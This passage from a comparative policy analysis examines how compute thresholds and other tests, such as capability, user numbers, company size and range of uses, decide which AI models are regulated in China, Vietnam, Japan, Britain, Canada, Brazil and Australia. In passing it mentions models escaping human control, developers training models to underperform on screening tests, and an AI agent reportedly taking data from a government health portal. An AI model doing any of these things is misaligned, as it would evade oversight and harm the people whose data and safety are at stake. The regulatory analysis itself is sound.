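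The better course is to use compute as an early warning and base the final decision on capability tests. A developer that expected to exceed a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP would tell MSIT before training, and the test results would then determine whether the full safety duties applied. For dangerous models below the threshold, the government would need a power of designation like the one in Kim Sung-won's bill, with published criteria and a right of appeal. The Assembly would have to add the duty to report and the power to designate, because Article 32 lets the cabinet set the compute standard by decree but not create either of these. Companies would understandably worry about giving officials their training plans, but the Act already offers some protection. According to ITIF, a person who leaks a company's confidential information obtained through work under the Act faces up to three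 years in prison.

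## Compute tests considered elsewhere in Asia

Legal scholars in China and government drafters in Vietnam included compute as a criterion in draft AI laws but set no numerical threshold. The Chinese draft remains a proposal, and Vietnam's compute criterion was dropped before the National Assembly passed the country's AI law in December 2025. Japan's government describes the most advanced AI systems in words rather than numbers and asks companies to manage the risks voluntarily.

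### China's scholars' draft

China has no general AI law yet. Six law scholars and an engineer from a government research institute proposed a complete text for one in *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), which CSET translated into English. The draft has no official standing, and AGORA's archive entry, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024), lists it as not enacted.

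Article 50 creates a class of "critical AI" with additional duties. It covers:

- AI applied to critical information infrastructure
- AI with a significant impact on personal rights such as life, freedom and dignity
- foundation models whose "compute, parameters, and scale of use" reach a level that the draft does not specify
- other cases that laws and administrative regulations specify

AI has to fit only one of these descriptions to be critical. A program that controls a power grid could be critical even if its developer trained it with only 10^20 FLOP. Compute matters only for foundation models, where it is one of three measures.

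The draft doesn't explain how to combine the three measures. Suppose one foundation model took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train and has 2 trillion parameters but only 10,000 users, while another took 10^24 FLOP and has 30 billion parameters and 200 million users. Probably neither is critical if a model must be high on every measure, but both are if one high value is enough. Officials might also weigh the three measures together, which would leave companies with the least certainty.

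Requiring a high parameter count as well would weaken the compute criterion. By the standard formula, a dense model with 100 billion parameters reaches 10^26 FLOP after about 167 trillion training tokens, while one with 2 trillion parameters and 5 trillion tokens uses only 6 × 10^25. A developer could stay below a parameter threshold by training a smaller model for longer. The parameter count is also ambiguous for mixture-of-experts models. If a model has 1 trillion parameters but uses 50 billion for each token, the two possible counts differ by a factor of 20.

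"Compute" is just as vague. Article 50 does not mention training, and the translation of Article 10 explains "compute" as "computing power", which can mean the capacity of a set of chips rather than the work they did for one model. Neither article mentions floating-point operations, fine-tuning or synthetic data. The draft leaves such details to the government departments that oversee AI, which would write the grading standards and adjust them as the technology develops. It gives no specific reason for including compute. The general grading system in Article 61 is based on AI's importance to economic and social development and how much harm it could do.

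Officials would identify critical AI and announce the results. A provider would then have to register within seven working days of receiving the decision. Unlike in Korea, a developer could not avoid the additional duties by privately concluding that its model was harmless. But officials would still have to find out how much compute the developer had used. The chapter on developers' duties does not require anyone to report total compute, though the draft lets officials question companies and copy their records.

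Developers and providers of critical AI would have to set up a specialised security office, publish the contact details of a responsible person, assess security risks at least once a year and prepare an emergency plan. Failing to class a large model as critical would matter less than in Korea, because the draft requires every developer and provider to assess security risks before offering a product, whatever its training compute.

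The draft's influence on the eventual law is uncertain. The editors' note to *人工智能法* (2024), a collection of short essays by Yang, Zhang and other scholars, cites this draft and a second expert proposal, the Model AI Law 2.0, as signs that academics increasingly favour legislation, but adds that the legislation's aims, structure and specific rules remain in dispute. *中國人工智能立法* (2026), an essay in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, reports that the Chinese state has committed to more research on AI legislation and to moving ahead with drafting. The essay warns against building the law around a list of risks, because that overlooks differences in what systems can do and where people use them. A compute threshold would capture some differences in what systems can do, but not where people use them.

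### What China's binding rules use instead

Companies that offer generative AI in China already have binding duties, which depend on the service and its content. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. *人工智能的法律探究* (King & Wood Mallesons, 2024) describes them as the country's first legislation specifically on generative AI. Providers whose services can shape public opinion or mobilise people must also undergo a security assessment and file details of their algorithms.

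The law firm Zhong Lun (2024) explains how older content rules apply to a service like ChatGPT, which is both a content producer and a platform. Content producers may not publish material that opposes the basic principles of the constitution or endangers national security. Platforms must manage accounts, check what users publish and respond to emergencies. Separate rules on "deep synthesis" (AI-generated or AI-altered media) require providers to control content by technical or human means.

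The provider of a popular chatbot built on a model trained with 10^22 FLOP can therefore have extensive duties, while the Interim Measures do not cover a model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP that a company uses only for its own research. This scope makes sense for rules about what the public sees, but it does little about a powerful model that causes harm inside the company that developed it or escapes human control before release.

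### Vietnam's two October drafts

Vietnam came closer to adopting a compute test. According to Baker McKenzie's *Vietnam's draft AI law*, the country passed a Law on Digital Technology Industry in June 2025 with some initial AI provisions. The Ministry of Science and Technology then drafted a separate AI law, and at least two versions from October 2025 contain a threshold for powerful general-purpose models.

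The version of 6 October, titled *Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025), or "Law on Artificial Intelligence", closely follows the EU. Under Article 22, a general-purpose model has systemic risk on any of these grounds:

- The total cumulative computation used to train it exceeds a threshold set by the government.
- It has a significant actual impact in Vietnam, judged by factors such as its number of users, its fields of application or its capacity to spread harmful content.
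- The National Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which the prime minister would chair, designates it on qualitative criteria, even if it is below the compute threshold.

A provider whose model exceeded the compute threshold would have to notify the authorities before putting it on the market. As with the EU's presumption, the provider could present technical arguments that the model posed no systemic risk. The draft does not specify who would judge these arguments or how quickly.

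Vietnam's draft law left the compute threshold to the government, which was to set it within six months of the law taking effect and review it periodically. Baker McKenzie's *Vietnam draft AI law for consultation released* (2025) gives 1 January 2026 as the planned starting date, so the threshold would have been due by 1 July. Until the government set it, no provider could have known whether its model's compute was high enough to require notification.

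The wording on compute is also inconsistent. Article 22(1) refers to a cumulative total, but the paragraph that leaves the number to the government describes it as a threshold of *năng lực tính toán*, "computing capacity". A rule on capacity would treat a week-long run and a year-long run on the same cluster alike, although the second uses 52 times as much compute. Article 22(1) is the better guide because it refers to a total used for training, but the government would have needed to specify which measure applied in its decree.

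The article also has no rule on which compute counts. The company in the earlier example, which used 9 × 10^25 FLOP on training and 1.5 × 10^25 on synthetic data, would have been far above a threshold of 10^25. If Vietnam had chosen 10^26, the result would have depended on whether the synthetic data counted, as it does in California. The company would at least have had an almost final total by the time it had to notify, because the duty arose only before release and the draft did not cover internal research and development.

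Developers of models with systemic risk would have had to run standardised evaluations and red-team tests, monitor the models continuously, report serious incidents and take cybersecurity measures. Open-source models would have been exempt from some of the documentation duties for general-purpose models unless they posed systemic risk, so a developer that published the parameters of a very large model would still have had the full duties.

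The version of 10 October, *Dự thảo Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025), loosened the test four days later. Its Article 22 covers a model whose "scale, computing capacity or scope of application" exceeds a technical threshold set by the government. The criterion no longer includes the words "cumulative" or "training". The government could have set the threshold using training compute as a measure of scale, or using the number of parameters, the speed of the developer's chips or the number of sectors using the model.

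This version also covers a model with high-impact capabilities that significantly affects many systems, economic sectors or users. A provider would also have to notify the authorities on this ground, so it would have to judge its own model. As in Korea, a company that underestimated its model's impact might never contact the government. Officials could still designate the model themselves if they learned of the mistake.

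The later draft is clearer about enforcement. The authorities could order a provider to reduce risks, suspend a model while they reassessed it, or remove it from the Vietnamese market if the provider did not comply or the model had serious consequences. But the draft is unclear about who defines the class: the government sets the technical threshold, while the Ministry of Science and Technology issues the criteria for identifying models with systemic risk. The article no longer contains the six-month deadline.

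### The law Vietnam passed

Vietnam's National Assembly passed the final text, *Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025), on 10 December, and it took effect on 1 March 2026. Its definitions and its chapter on risk classification contain no compute test, no category of general-purpose models and no concept of systemic risk. Article 9 divides AI systems into high, medium and low risk. The criteria are a system's impact on human rights, safety and security, its field of use, the range of its users and the scale of its effects.

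The test was therefore removed from the bill between 10 October and 10 December. The public could comment on the ministry's draft until 20 October, and the record of the Ministry of Justice's appraisal of the bill, *Báo cáo thẩm định dự án Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025), is dated 18 October. The Assembly's library lists two further drafts from the session that began on 20 October, under the title *Dự thảo Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo lần 1, 2* (2025). The entry's keywords include *rủi ro hệ thống*, the October drafts' term for systemic risk. This suggests that the category may have reached the Assembly, but the evidence is weak, since a librarian could also have used the words for the risks of AI systems in general.

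No official reason for the deletion is known. Rajah & Tann Asia's *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026* (2026) reports that the drafters took many of the law's concepts from the EU's AI Act, so they certainly knew the European model. A plausible explanation is that legislators were simplifying the law as a whole. The 6 October draft had four levels of risk and a separate section on general-purpose models, while the final law has three levels and a list of prohibited acts. The law also commits the state to measures proportionate to risk and to encouraging voluntary compliance. If so, legislators removed the compute test along with a whole layer of regulation and did not necessarily decide that compute was a bad measure.

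The deletion changes who is responsible for a powerful model. Suppose a company trains one with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and licenses it to two customers, who offer it under their own names. One uses it in a general chatbot, and the other uses it in software that recommends treatment in hospitals. Under the 6 October draft, the company that trained the model would have had to test it and reduce systemic risks if the government had set the threshold at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. Under the final law, each customer classifies its own system. The hospital software is probably high-risk, and the chatbot is probably medium-risk, the level for systems that may mislead people who do not realise they are dealing with AI.

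The original developer must still help keep the system safe and, after a serious incident, fix, suspend or recall it and notify the authorities. But the detailed obligations for high-risk systems fall on providers and deployers, the companies that put a system on the market or use it in their business. The hospital supplier may therefore have to manage risks in a model whose training it cannot inspect, much like the modifier in the Korean example.

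Providers of medium-risk and high-risk systems must send their classification to the Ministry of Science and Technology before use, and the authorities can demand a new one if they find errors. This gives the ministry more information about ordinary products than Korea's Article 32 does, but it may learn little about training compute. Providers do not have to disclose source code, parameters or trade secrets when they explain their systems to officials, and a developer could well claim that its compute total is a trade secret.

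The government would struggle to reintroduce a compute test through its power to fill in the details of Article 9, because the article already lists the criteria and training compute is not among them. A model trained with a lot of compute may have only ten users and affect few people, which weakens any argument by officials that compute indicates the scale of a system's effects. Setting a clear compute threshold would require an amendment to the law.

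According to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026), the government issued its first detailed rules, Decree 142, on 30 April 2026, and they took effect the next day. The official list of high-risk systems was still pending in early June. For those systems, Article 15 of the decree ties risk management to purpose, scope of deployment and level of risk, as Nam Dương explains in *How is the high-risk artificial intelligence system managed from May 2026?*

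Law firms disagree about whether the AI provisions in Vietnam's earlier digital technology law still apply. Rajah & Tann Asia report that the new law replaces them, while Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Vietnam's new Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes them as continuing alongside it. According to Baker McKenzie's summary, the October draft would have replaced them. Until the government clarifies this, a company would be wise to check both laws.

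### Japan's definition in words

Under a 2024 proposal from within Japan's ruling Liberal Democratic Party, the government would have designated the developers of large foundation models. Such a rule needs a measure of "large", and training compute is an obvious candidate. But the AI Promotion Act, promulgated in June 2025 and fully in force since that September, relies on government guidance and cooperation by companies rather than on a compute threshold. Under Article 13 of the Act, the government's AI Strategy Headquarters adopted a guideline in December 2025 to encourage voluntary action by everyone involved in AI.

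Japan's separate guidelines for business, which two ministries first issued in April 2024, do single out "advanced AI systems". A March 2026 draft of version 1.2, *AI事業者ガイドライン* (2026), defines these as the most advanced AI systems, including the most advanced foundation models and generative AI systems. The definition comes from the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 began in 2023 to agree on international principles for AI.

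A definition of this kind doesn't become outdated as chips and training methods improve, because "most advanced" always refers to the current frontier. But a developer that has trained a model with, say, 5 × 10^25 FLOP cannot tell whether it belongs to the group, or whether it will leave the group when a competitor releases something better. The Korean decree's technology condition has the same weakness, but under the decree a legal duty can depend on whether a model meets the condition.

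The boundary matters little in Japan because the guidelines are not binding, and the consequence they mention for inadequate precautions is lost business if the public disapproves. The March draft also appears to retitle the section on advanced systems after the Hiroshima Process principles for all AI actors, which would make the boundary even less important.

The draft defines training as determining or improving a model's parameters, including pretraining and later adjustments such as fine-tuning, but it does not use the definition to count compute. It lists data collection and preprocessing as separate steps in a developer's work. If Japan adopted a compute threshold with this definition, fine-tuning would count but data cleaning probably would not, whereas the Korean draft notice counts both. The guidelines also treat the large amount of computation that generative AI requires as an environmental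 problem, and they recommend lighter models and choosing a suitable model for each task.

The ministries say they prefer non-binding guidance because Japan hopes AI will help with the labour shortage in its ageing society, legislation lags behind the technology, and detailed rules of conduct could hold back innovation. These reasons have less force against a compute threshold than against binding duties in general. A law can leave the number to a decree, as Korea's does, so that the government can change it quickly. A high threshold also exempts almost every company, including those that use AI to make up for missing workers.

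Japanese developers may still encounter compute thresholds abroad. The guidelines tell companies operating across borders to follow local law, and note that some countries are considering safety evaluations of advanced systems before release. A Japanese company that trained a system with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and offered it in Korea would have to check whether Article 32 applied, even though no Japanese rule required it to calculate the system's training compute.

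### The texts compared

| Text | Legal status | Compute test and number | What counts | Who sets or applies the criteria | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: scholars' draft, 2024 | Proposal, not enacted | One of three measures for foundation models; no number | Compute, parameters and scale of use, without further detail | Government departments | None for compute; grading generally reflects importance and possible harm |
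| China: Interim Measures on generative AI | In force since August 2023 | None | Public availability and influence on public opinion | Government regulators | Not a choice about compute; the related content rules target illegal and harmful material |
| Vietnam: draft of 6 October 2025 | Superseded | Enough by itself for systemic risk, unless rebutted; number left open | Cumulative training compute | Government sets the number; national AI committee can designate models below it | None known |
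| Vietnam: draft of 10 October 2025 | Superseded | Compute is one possible measure; number left open | Scale, computing capacity or scope of application | Government sets the threshold; science ministry issues criteria | None known for the looser wording |
| Vietnam: AI law of December 2025 | In force since March 2026 | None in the definitions or risk classification | Impact, field of use, users and scale of effects | Providers classify; authorities can demand a new classification | None known for dropping the test |
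| Japan: AI Promotion Act, 2025 | Fully in force since September 2025 | None | No threshold to count towards | Government issues guidance | Guidance under the Act encourages voluntary action |
| Japan: business guidelines, draft version 1.2, 2026 | Non-binding | None | Whether a system is among the most advanced | Two ministries write the definition; companies apply it | Legislation lags behind technology, and detailed duties could hold back innovation |

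## Compute tests considered in Britain, Canada, Australia and Brazil

In February 2024, Britain's government proposed using training compute and tests of models' abilities to choose which AI developers to regulate, but it gave no compute figure. Australia's government asked the public about compute thresholds later that year. In November 2026, it announced binding duties for "frontier AI" companies without specifying how it would identify those companies. The main Canadian and Brazilian proposals relied on a system's range of uses or its likely effects.

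### Britain's compound threshold

The UK government set out its plan in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, its response to a consultation on an AI white paper. It wanted existing regulators to deal with most AI according to its use, but made an exception for highly capable general-purpose systems because current law often does not cover the companies that develop them. In the government's hypothetical example, an accountancy firm buys a recruitment tool that rejects a qualified woman because a foreign company trained the underlying model on biased data. The accountancy firm would normally be liable under equality law, even though it cannot fix the model.

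New duties for developers would require a rule for which developers they cover. The government proposed "dynamic thresholds" that it could adjust quickly as AI advanced. It said the first ones could be based on forecasts of a model's capabilities, with training compute and benchmark results in risky areas as the two proxies. It also said a range of thresholds might be needed, but did not settle what a "compound threshold" would look like.

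The consultation had asked whether compute was a useful tool for governing foundation models. Half of the respondents considered it an inadequate proxy, and some preferred to assess a model's capabilities and applications. The UK government accepted that compute was imperfect and promised to define the scope of any rules by capabilities wherever possible. It kept compute in the plan because some controls might have to be in place before anyone knows what a model can do.

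The government did not explain how to combine the two proxies, but its reference to forecasts suggests one method. Suppose that models have so far followed this pattern on a test of hacking skill, where C is training compute in FLOP:

score = 50 + 10 × log₁₀(C ÷ 10^25)

If a model trained with 10^25 FLOP scores 50, each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points, and the government regards a score of 55 as dangerous, the matching compute threshold is about 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP. A developer planning a larger run would know before starting that the rules applied. If a better training method later raised every score by 5 points, the matching threshold would fall to 10^25 FLOP.

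These figures are invented, and real abilities do not improve so smoothly. With this formula, a 3-point error in the forecast changes the compute threshold by a factor of two. Still, the method would give the government a reason for its threshold, which MSIT did not offer for 10^26, and a routine for changing it.

"Compound threshold" could also mean two separate conditions. A model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP that scores 60 would then be covered if meeting one condition was enough, but not if it had to meet both. Requiring both would resemble the Korean decree, while requiring only one would cover efficient models that a compute count misses.

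Neither version would initially have covered specialised systems. The government wanted to start with general-purpose systems and said it might later need to place new responsibilities on developers of highly capable narrow ones. A model that only designs viruses could therefore have been excluded at first, however well it performed.

### What became of the British plan

The British government expected every country to need binding rules eventually, but it would propose them only if voluntary measures and existing powers proved insufficient. Seven leading companies had already published their safety policies at its request. Developers had also promised its new AI Safety Institute priority access to their systems, although the institute was not a regulator and could not force them to provide it.

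Labour won the general election in July 2024. In that month's King's Speech, which sets out a government's programme, it promised to seek appropriate legislation for developers of the most powerful AI models, but gave no threshold. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* says the government was then drafting such legislation, and argues that frontier AI may need more centralised oversight than the existing regulators provide.

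Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, introduced the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill as a private member's bill in November 2023, and again in March 2025 after the first version lapsed at the general election. It would create an AI authority to coordinate the existing regulators. The bill defines AI by what the technology does, such as interpreting data and making predictions, so its scope does not depend on training compute. Private members' bills rarely become law without government support.

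Britain apparently still had no statutory compute threshold in late 2026. Kim Dong-won's November 2026 overview of frontier AI rules covers the EU, California, New York, Australia and Korea but not Britain. That omission is consistent with Britain having no threshold, although a short article for Korean readers is weak evidence on British law. The 2024 proposal remains the fullest official account of how a British test might work, but it came from a government that has since lost office.

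### Range of uses in Canada, effects in Brazil

Canada's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27. The original text regulated "high-impact" systems and left the criteria for identifying them to later regulations. In November 2023 François-Philippe Champagne, the minister responsible, sent amendments to a parliamentary committee. They listed seven classes of high-impact use, such as hiring and health care, and added separate duties for general-purpose systems.

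The amendments defined a general-purpose system as one that its developer designs for many fields and purposes, or designs so that others can adapt it to them. The definition contains no compute figure, so a chatbot would have qualified whether it was trained with 10^22 or 10^26 FLOP, and a weather model would not have qualified however much compute its training took. Because the Act left so much to regulations, the government might still have used compute later, for instance to decide how much testing a system needed. The bill lapsed before that could happen, when Parliament was prorogued on 6 January 2025.

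Brazil's Senate passed Bill 2338/2023 on 10 December 2024. The bill uses the EU's term "systemic risk" but defines it by outcome, as possible harmful effects of a general-purpose and generative system that significantly affect fundamental rights. Developers would have to assess the expected level of risk in advance, including systemic risk, and additional duties would apply to models with systemic risk.

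The Brazilian test resembles the third condition of the Korean decree, but without the compute condition that precedes it. In Korea, a developer that used 10^24 FLOP can tell from a simple calculation that it isn't covered, whereas in Brazil it would have to consider how its model might affect people's rights. The Brazilian test could cover a dangerous small model, but only if the developer assessed it honestly or the authorities noticed a mistake.

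The Senate's text leaves the detailed criteria to a network of regulators coordinated by the data protection authority, ANPD. The regulators could adopt training compute as an indicator, since developers cannot tell from a definition based on effects which models to assess first. The bill went to the Chamber of Deputies after the Senate vote. If the deputies amend it, it returns to the Senate. It is unconfirmed whether they have since voted or changed these provisions.

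### Australia's first plan and its withdrawal

Australia's government also began with a broad definition. Its September 2024 *Proposals paper for introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* defined a general-purpose model by the range of purposes it can serve, either directly or after someone adapts it. The Canadian amendments referred to what the developer designed the system for. If a company trained a language model only to summarise court judgments, but customers could easily turn it into a general assistant, the model would be general-purpose in Australia and arguably not in Canada.

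The Australian definition has no compute figure either. The government asked the public which indicators should make a general-purpose model high-risk. It gave thresholds of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP as an example, alongside advice from a scientific panel or from government, but did not choose among them.

A high-risk model would have had to meet ten "guardrails", including risk management, testing and human control. According to Chambers' *Australian Government takes the next step to legislate AI in Australia*, the government also wanted to know whether all general-purpose models should face all of these duties, only some, or additional ones. A compute threshold could have separated the models with full duties from the rest.

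In November 2024, an Australian Senate committee recommended that the law explicitly define general-purpose models as high-risk, as TechRepublic's *Australia Views OpenAI, Meta, and Google LLMs as High Risk* reports. The committee's complaints were about the largest technology companies, including their market power and their use of personal and copyrighted material. But its definition would also have covered a student's small language model. A threshold based on compute or company size would have fitted the complaints better.

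Australia's government dropped its plan for a dedicated AI Act in 2025, so it never decided on a compute test. It relied on existing laws and voluntary standards instead, according to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI, data centre laws in policy pivot*. In its national AI plan, it made existing regulators responsible for AI harms in their own fields and created an AI Safety Institute to advise them, according to the Australian Government's *Keep Australians safe*.

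### Megawatts instead of FLOP

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese reversed course in July 2026 and announced national AI standards, with legislation expected in early 2027. A consultation that September introduced a threshold related to compute, but for data centres rather than models. Mondaq's *Australia's AI Infrastructure Consultation* (2026) describes three tiers, based on the capacity of a data centre's electricity connection. Data centres below 30 megawatts (MW) would be exempt, those from 30 to 100 MW would have baseline duties, and larger ones would have substantial duties on energy, water and worker training. A company whose data centres total 150 MW or more would also be in the top tier, so it could not avoid the rules by building several smaller ones.

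A megawatt threshold, much like one in FLOP/s, measures a data centre's capacity rather than the computation used to train one model. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, and runs at 40% of a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s, a 100 MW centre could power about 71,000 chips and perform 10^26 operations in about 40 days. A 30 MW centre would need about 135 days. A company could therefore train a model above the Korean threshold in a centre just small enough to be exempt, and newer chips would shorten the time needed.

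That would make megawatts a poor test for dangerous models, though it is not a flaw in a rule about electricity and water. A large centre might also be used only to answer customers' questions or store photographs. The consultation separately covered frontier labs that Australia authorises to carry out "large-scale" training. These labs could have to meet minimum safety expectations and report AI incidents. The summary gives no figure for "large-scale", and the conditions would in any case not cover models trained abroad.

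### Duties for frontier companies

On 8 October 2026, Australian assistant minister Andrew Charlton outlined a possible approach to the most powerful models. ixbt.com's *Австралия пойдёт по пути техники безопасности* (2026) reports that the state would set a standard for a developer's safety process, and the developer would be responsible for finding, testing and managing the risks. Charlton argued that voluntary codes are too weak under competitive pressure and that detailed rules become outdated with each generation of models. He compared the approach to workplace safety and banking supervision, among other things.

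Workplace safety law works without a coverage threshold because it applies to almost every employer and requires each to do what is reasonably practicable. Australia could treat AI developers the same way, so that a company fine-tuning a small model would need a short check and one training a leading model would need a large safety team. But the government has chosen to regulate only frontier companies, so it still needs a rule to identify them.

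The plan announced on 10 November followed a breach in June, when an OpenAI agent took information from a government health portal for Medicare statistics. The company informed the government only in September. Under the plan, frontier companies would have to maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, manage serious risks, publish safety frameworks, report incidents quickly, allow independent evaluation of their models and adapt to updated standards. The law firm Piper Alderman's briefing *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the announcement contains no draft law, starting date or threshold.

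The Australian government describes frontier AI only as the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge of current capability. This is as vague as Japan's phrase "most advanced" systems, but in Australia a company that misjudged whether its models fit the description could face significant penalties.

It is also unclear whether the duties would apply to individual models or to whole companies. iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* quotes a joint statement in which ministers apply the protections to "all frontier AI companies that wish to operate in Australia". A company with one leading model and five older ones might have duties for all six, or only for the leading one. The words "wish to operate" could exclude a foreign lab with no Australian customers, although its agent could break into an Australian website just as easily. Korea's Act covers AI that affects users in the country,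 so officials there could at least argue that it applies in such a case.

The coverage test matters for the plan's duty to report incidents. If only frontier companies must report, the government might never hear of a breach by an agent built on a smaller model, even though it could learn of an identical breach by a leading model's agent within days. Limiting costly evaluations to a few developers makes sense, but a short incident report costs much less, so the legislation could require one from every company that operates such agents.

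Australia's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence has since made 46 non-binding recommendations, summarised in Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2 December 2026). The committee wants evaluators embedded in frontier labs with "employee-like access" to systems and activities. Labs that train abroad could satisfy this through the international network of AI safety institutes. The summary mentions no compute figure or other numerical test for deciding which labs to include.

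Embedded evaluators could also help with a compute rule. With access to training logs, they could check the number of chips, their utilisation and the operations used in abandoned runs, which outsiders can only estimate. But someone would first have to decide which labs are important enough to have an evaluator. The government itself plans to give the assessments to its AI Safety Institute, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, so it would need to decide whether the institute's staff work inside the labs or test models from outside.

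### Five models under five tests

The proposals use different signs of danger, and the differences are easiest to see with examples. Suppose regulators consider five invented models:

- a leading chatbot, trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP by a company with $20 billion in revenue, with 200 million users
- an unreleased general-purpose model of 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which the same company uses only for its own research
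- a start-up's general-purpose model of 8 × 10^24 FLOP, distilled from a larger one, with 50,000 users
- a university's virus-design model of 10^24 FLOP, with 300 users
- an older chatbot of 10^24 FLOP from a company with $1 billion in revenue, with 100 million users

Thorough tests would show that every model except the older chatbot could help someone cause a disaster. The table's threshold of 10 million users is invented, and the revenue figure is California's.

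| Model | At least 10^26 FLOP | Many uses | Dangerous capability | Over 10 million users | Revenue over $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading chatbot | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unreleased model | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Start-up's model | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Virus-design model | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Older chatbot | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Capability tests find all four dangerous models only if evaluators test for the right danger in each. A hacking test would miss the virus-design model, and no standard test exists for an ability nobody has anticipated. A compute threshold, by contrast, flags a very large model before anyone knows what to look for.

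Testing every model is also expensive. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that this burden would ruin many start-ups and that most of the tests would be pointless. If developers released 2,000 models a year and a full evaluation cost $50,000, testing them all would cost $100 million. If only 40 of those models exceeded a compute threshold, testing just those would cost $2 million. But the threshold would exempt both the start-up and the university from testing.

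Regulators could avoid part of this choice with a cheap automated test. If it cost $500 per model and 60 models went on to a full evaluation, the total would be $4 million. The short test would miss some dangers, and developers could train their models to do badly on it. Even so, Transformer's objection to full evaluations for everyone doesn't apply to every test based on capability.

A threshold based on user numbers addresses a different kind of harm. It would cover the older chatbot, which has modest abilities and was trained with only 1% of the compute in the Korean threshold, but would endanger 10,000 people if it gave dangerous medical advice to one user in 10,000. It would not cover the unreleased model, the start-up's model or the virus-design model, and a developer that publishes its model's parameters may not know how many people use them. User numbers therefore suit consumer protection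 rules better than rules on sabotage or loss of control.

Company size mainly shows who can afford to comply. It doesn't distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones, or large training runs from small ones. A new company with billions from investors could train a leading model before it earns any revenue. Size is more useful for deciding how much paperwork to require once another test has identified the model, which is roughly how California uses it.

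The range-of-uses test in the Canadian and Australian definitions covers both the older chatbot and the leading one, but not the virus-design model. The test makes sense if the aim is to give all developers of general-purpose models some basic duties, but it would cover far too many companies for the full duties that Australia now plans.

Of these methods, only designation by a regulator could cover any of the five. An official could include the virus-design model for its abilities and the older chatbot for its reach. But the official has to know the model exists, ideally before the university publishes its parameters.

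Australia's drafters could combine designation with a notification threshold based on training compute, which companies already calculate. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would match the EU's, and the committee recommends alignment with international standards where appropriate. The regulator would then learn of the leading chatbot and the unreleased model before they were trained. The start-up's model, at 8 × 10^24 FLOP, would fall just below the threshold and the virus-design model far below it, so the regulator would need incident reports, evaluators or outside researchers to find them. If the law keeps the phrase "frontier AI", it should also specify whether a small specialised model can qualify. Otherwise the regulator might learn of the virus-design model but have no power to designate it.
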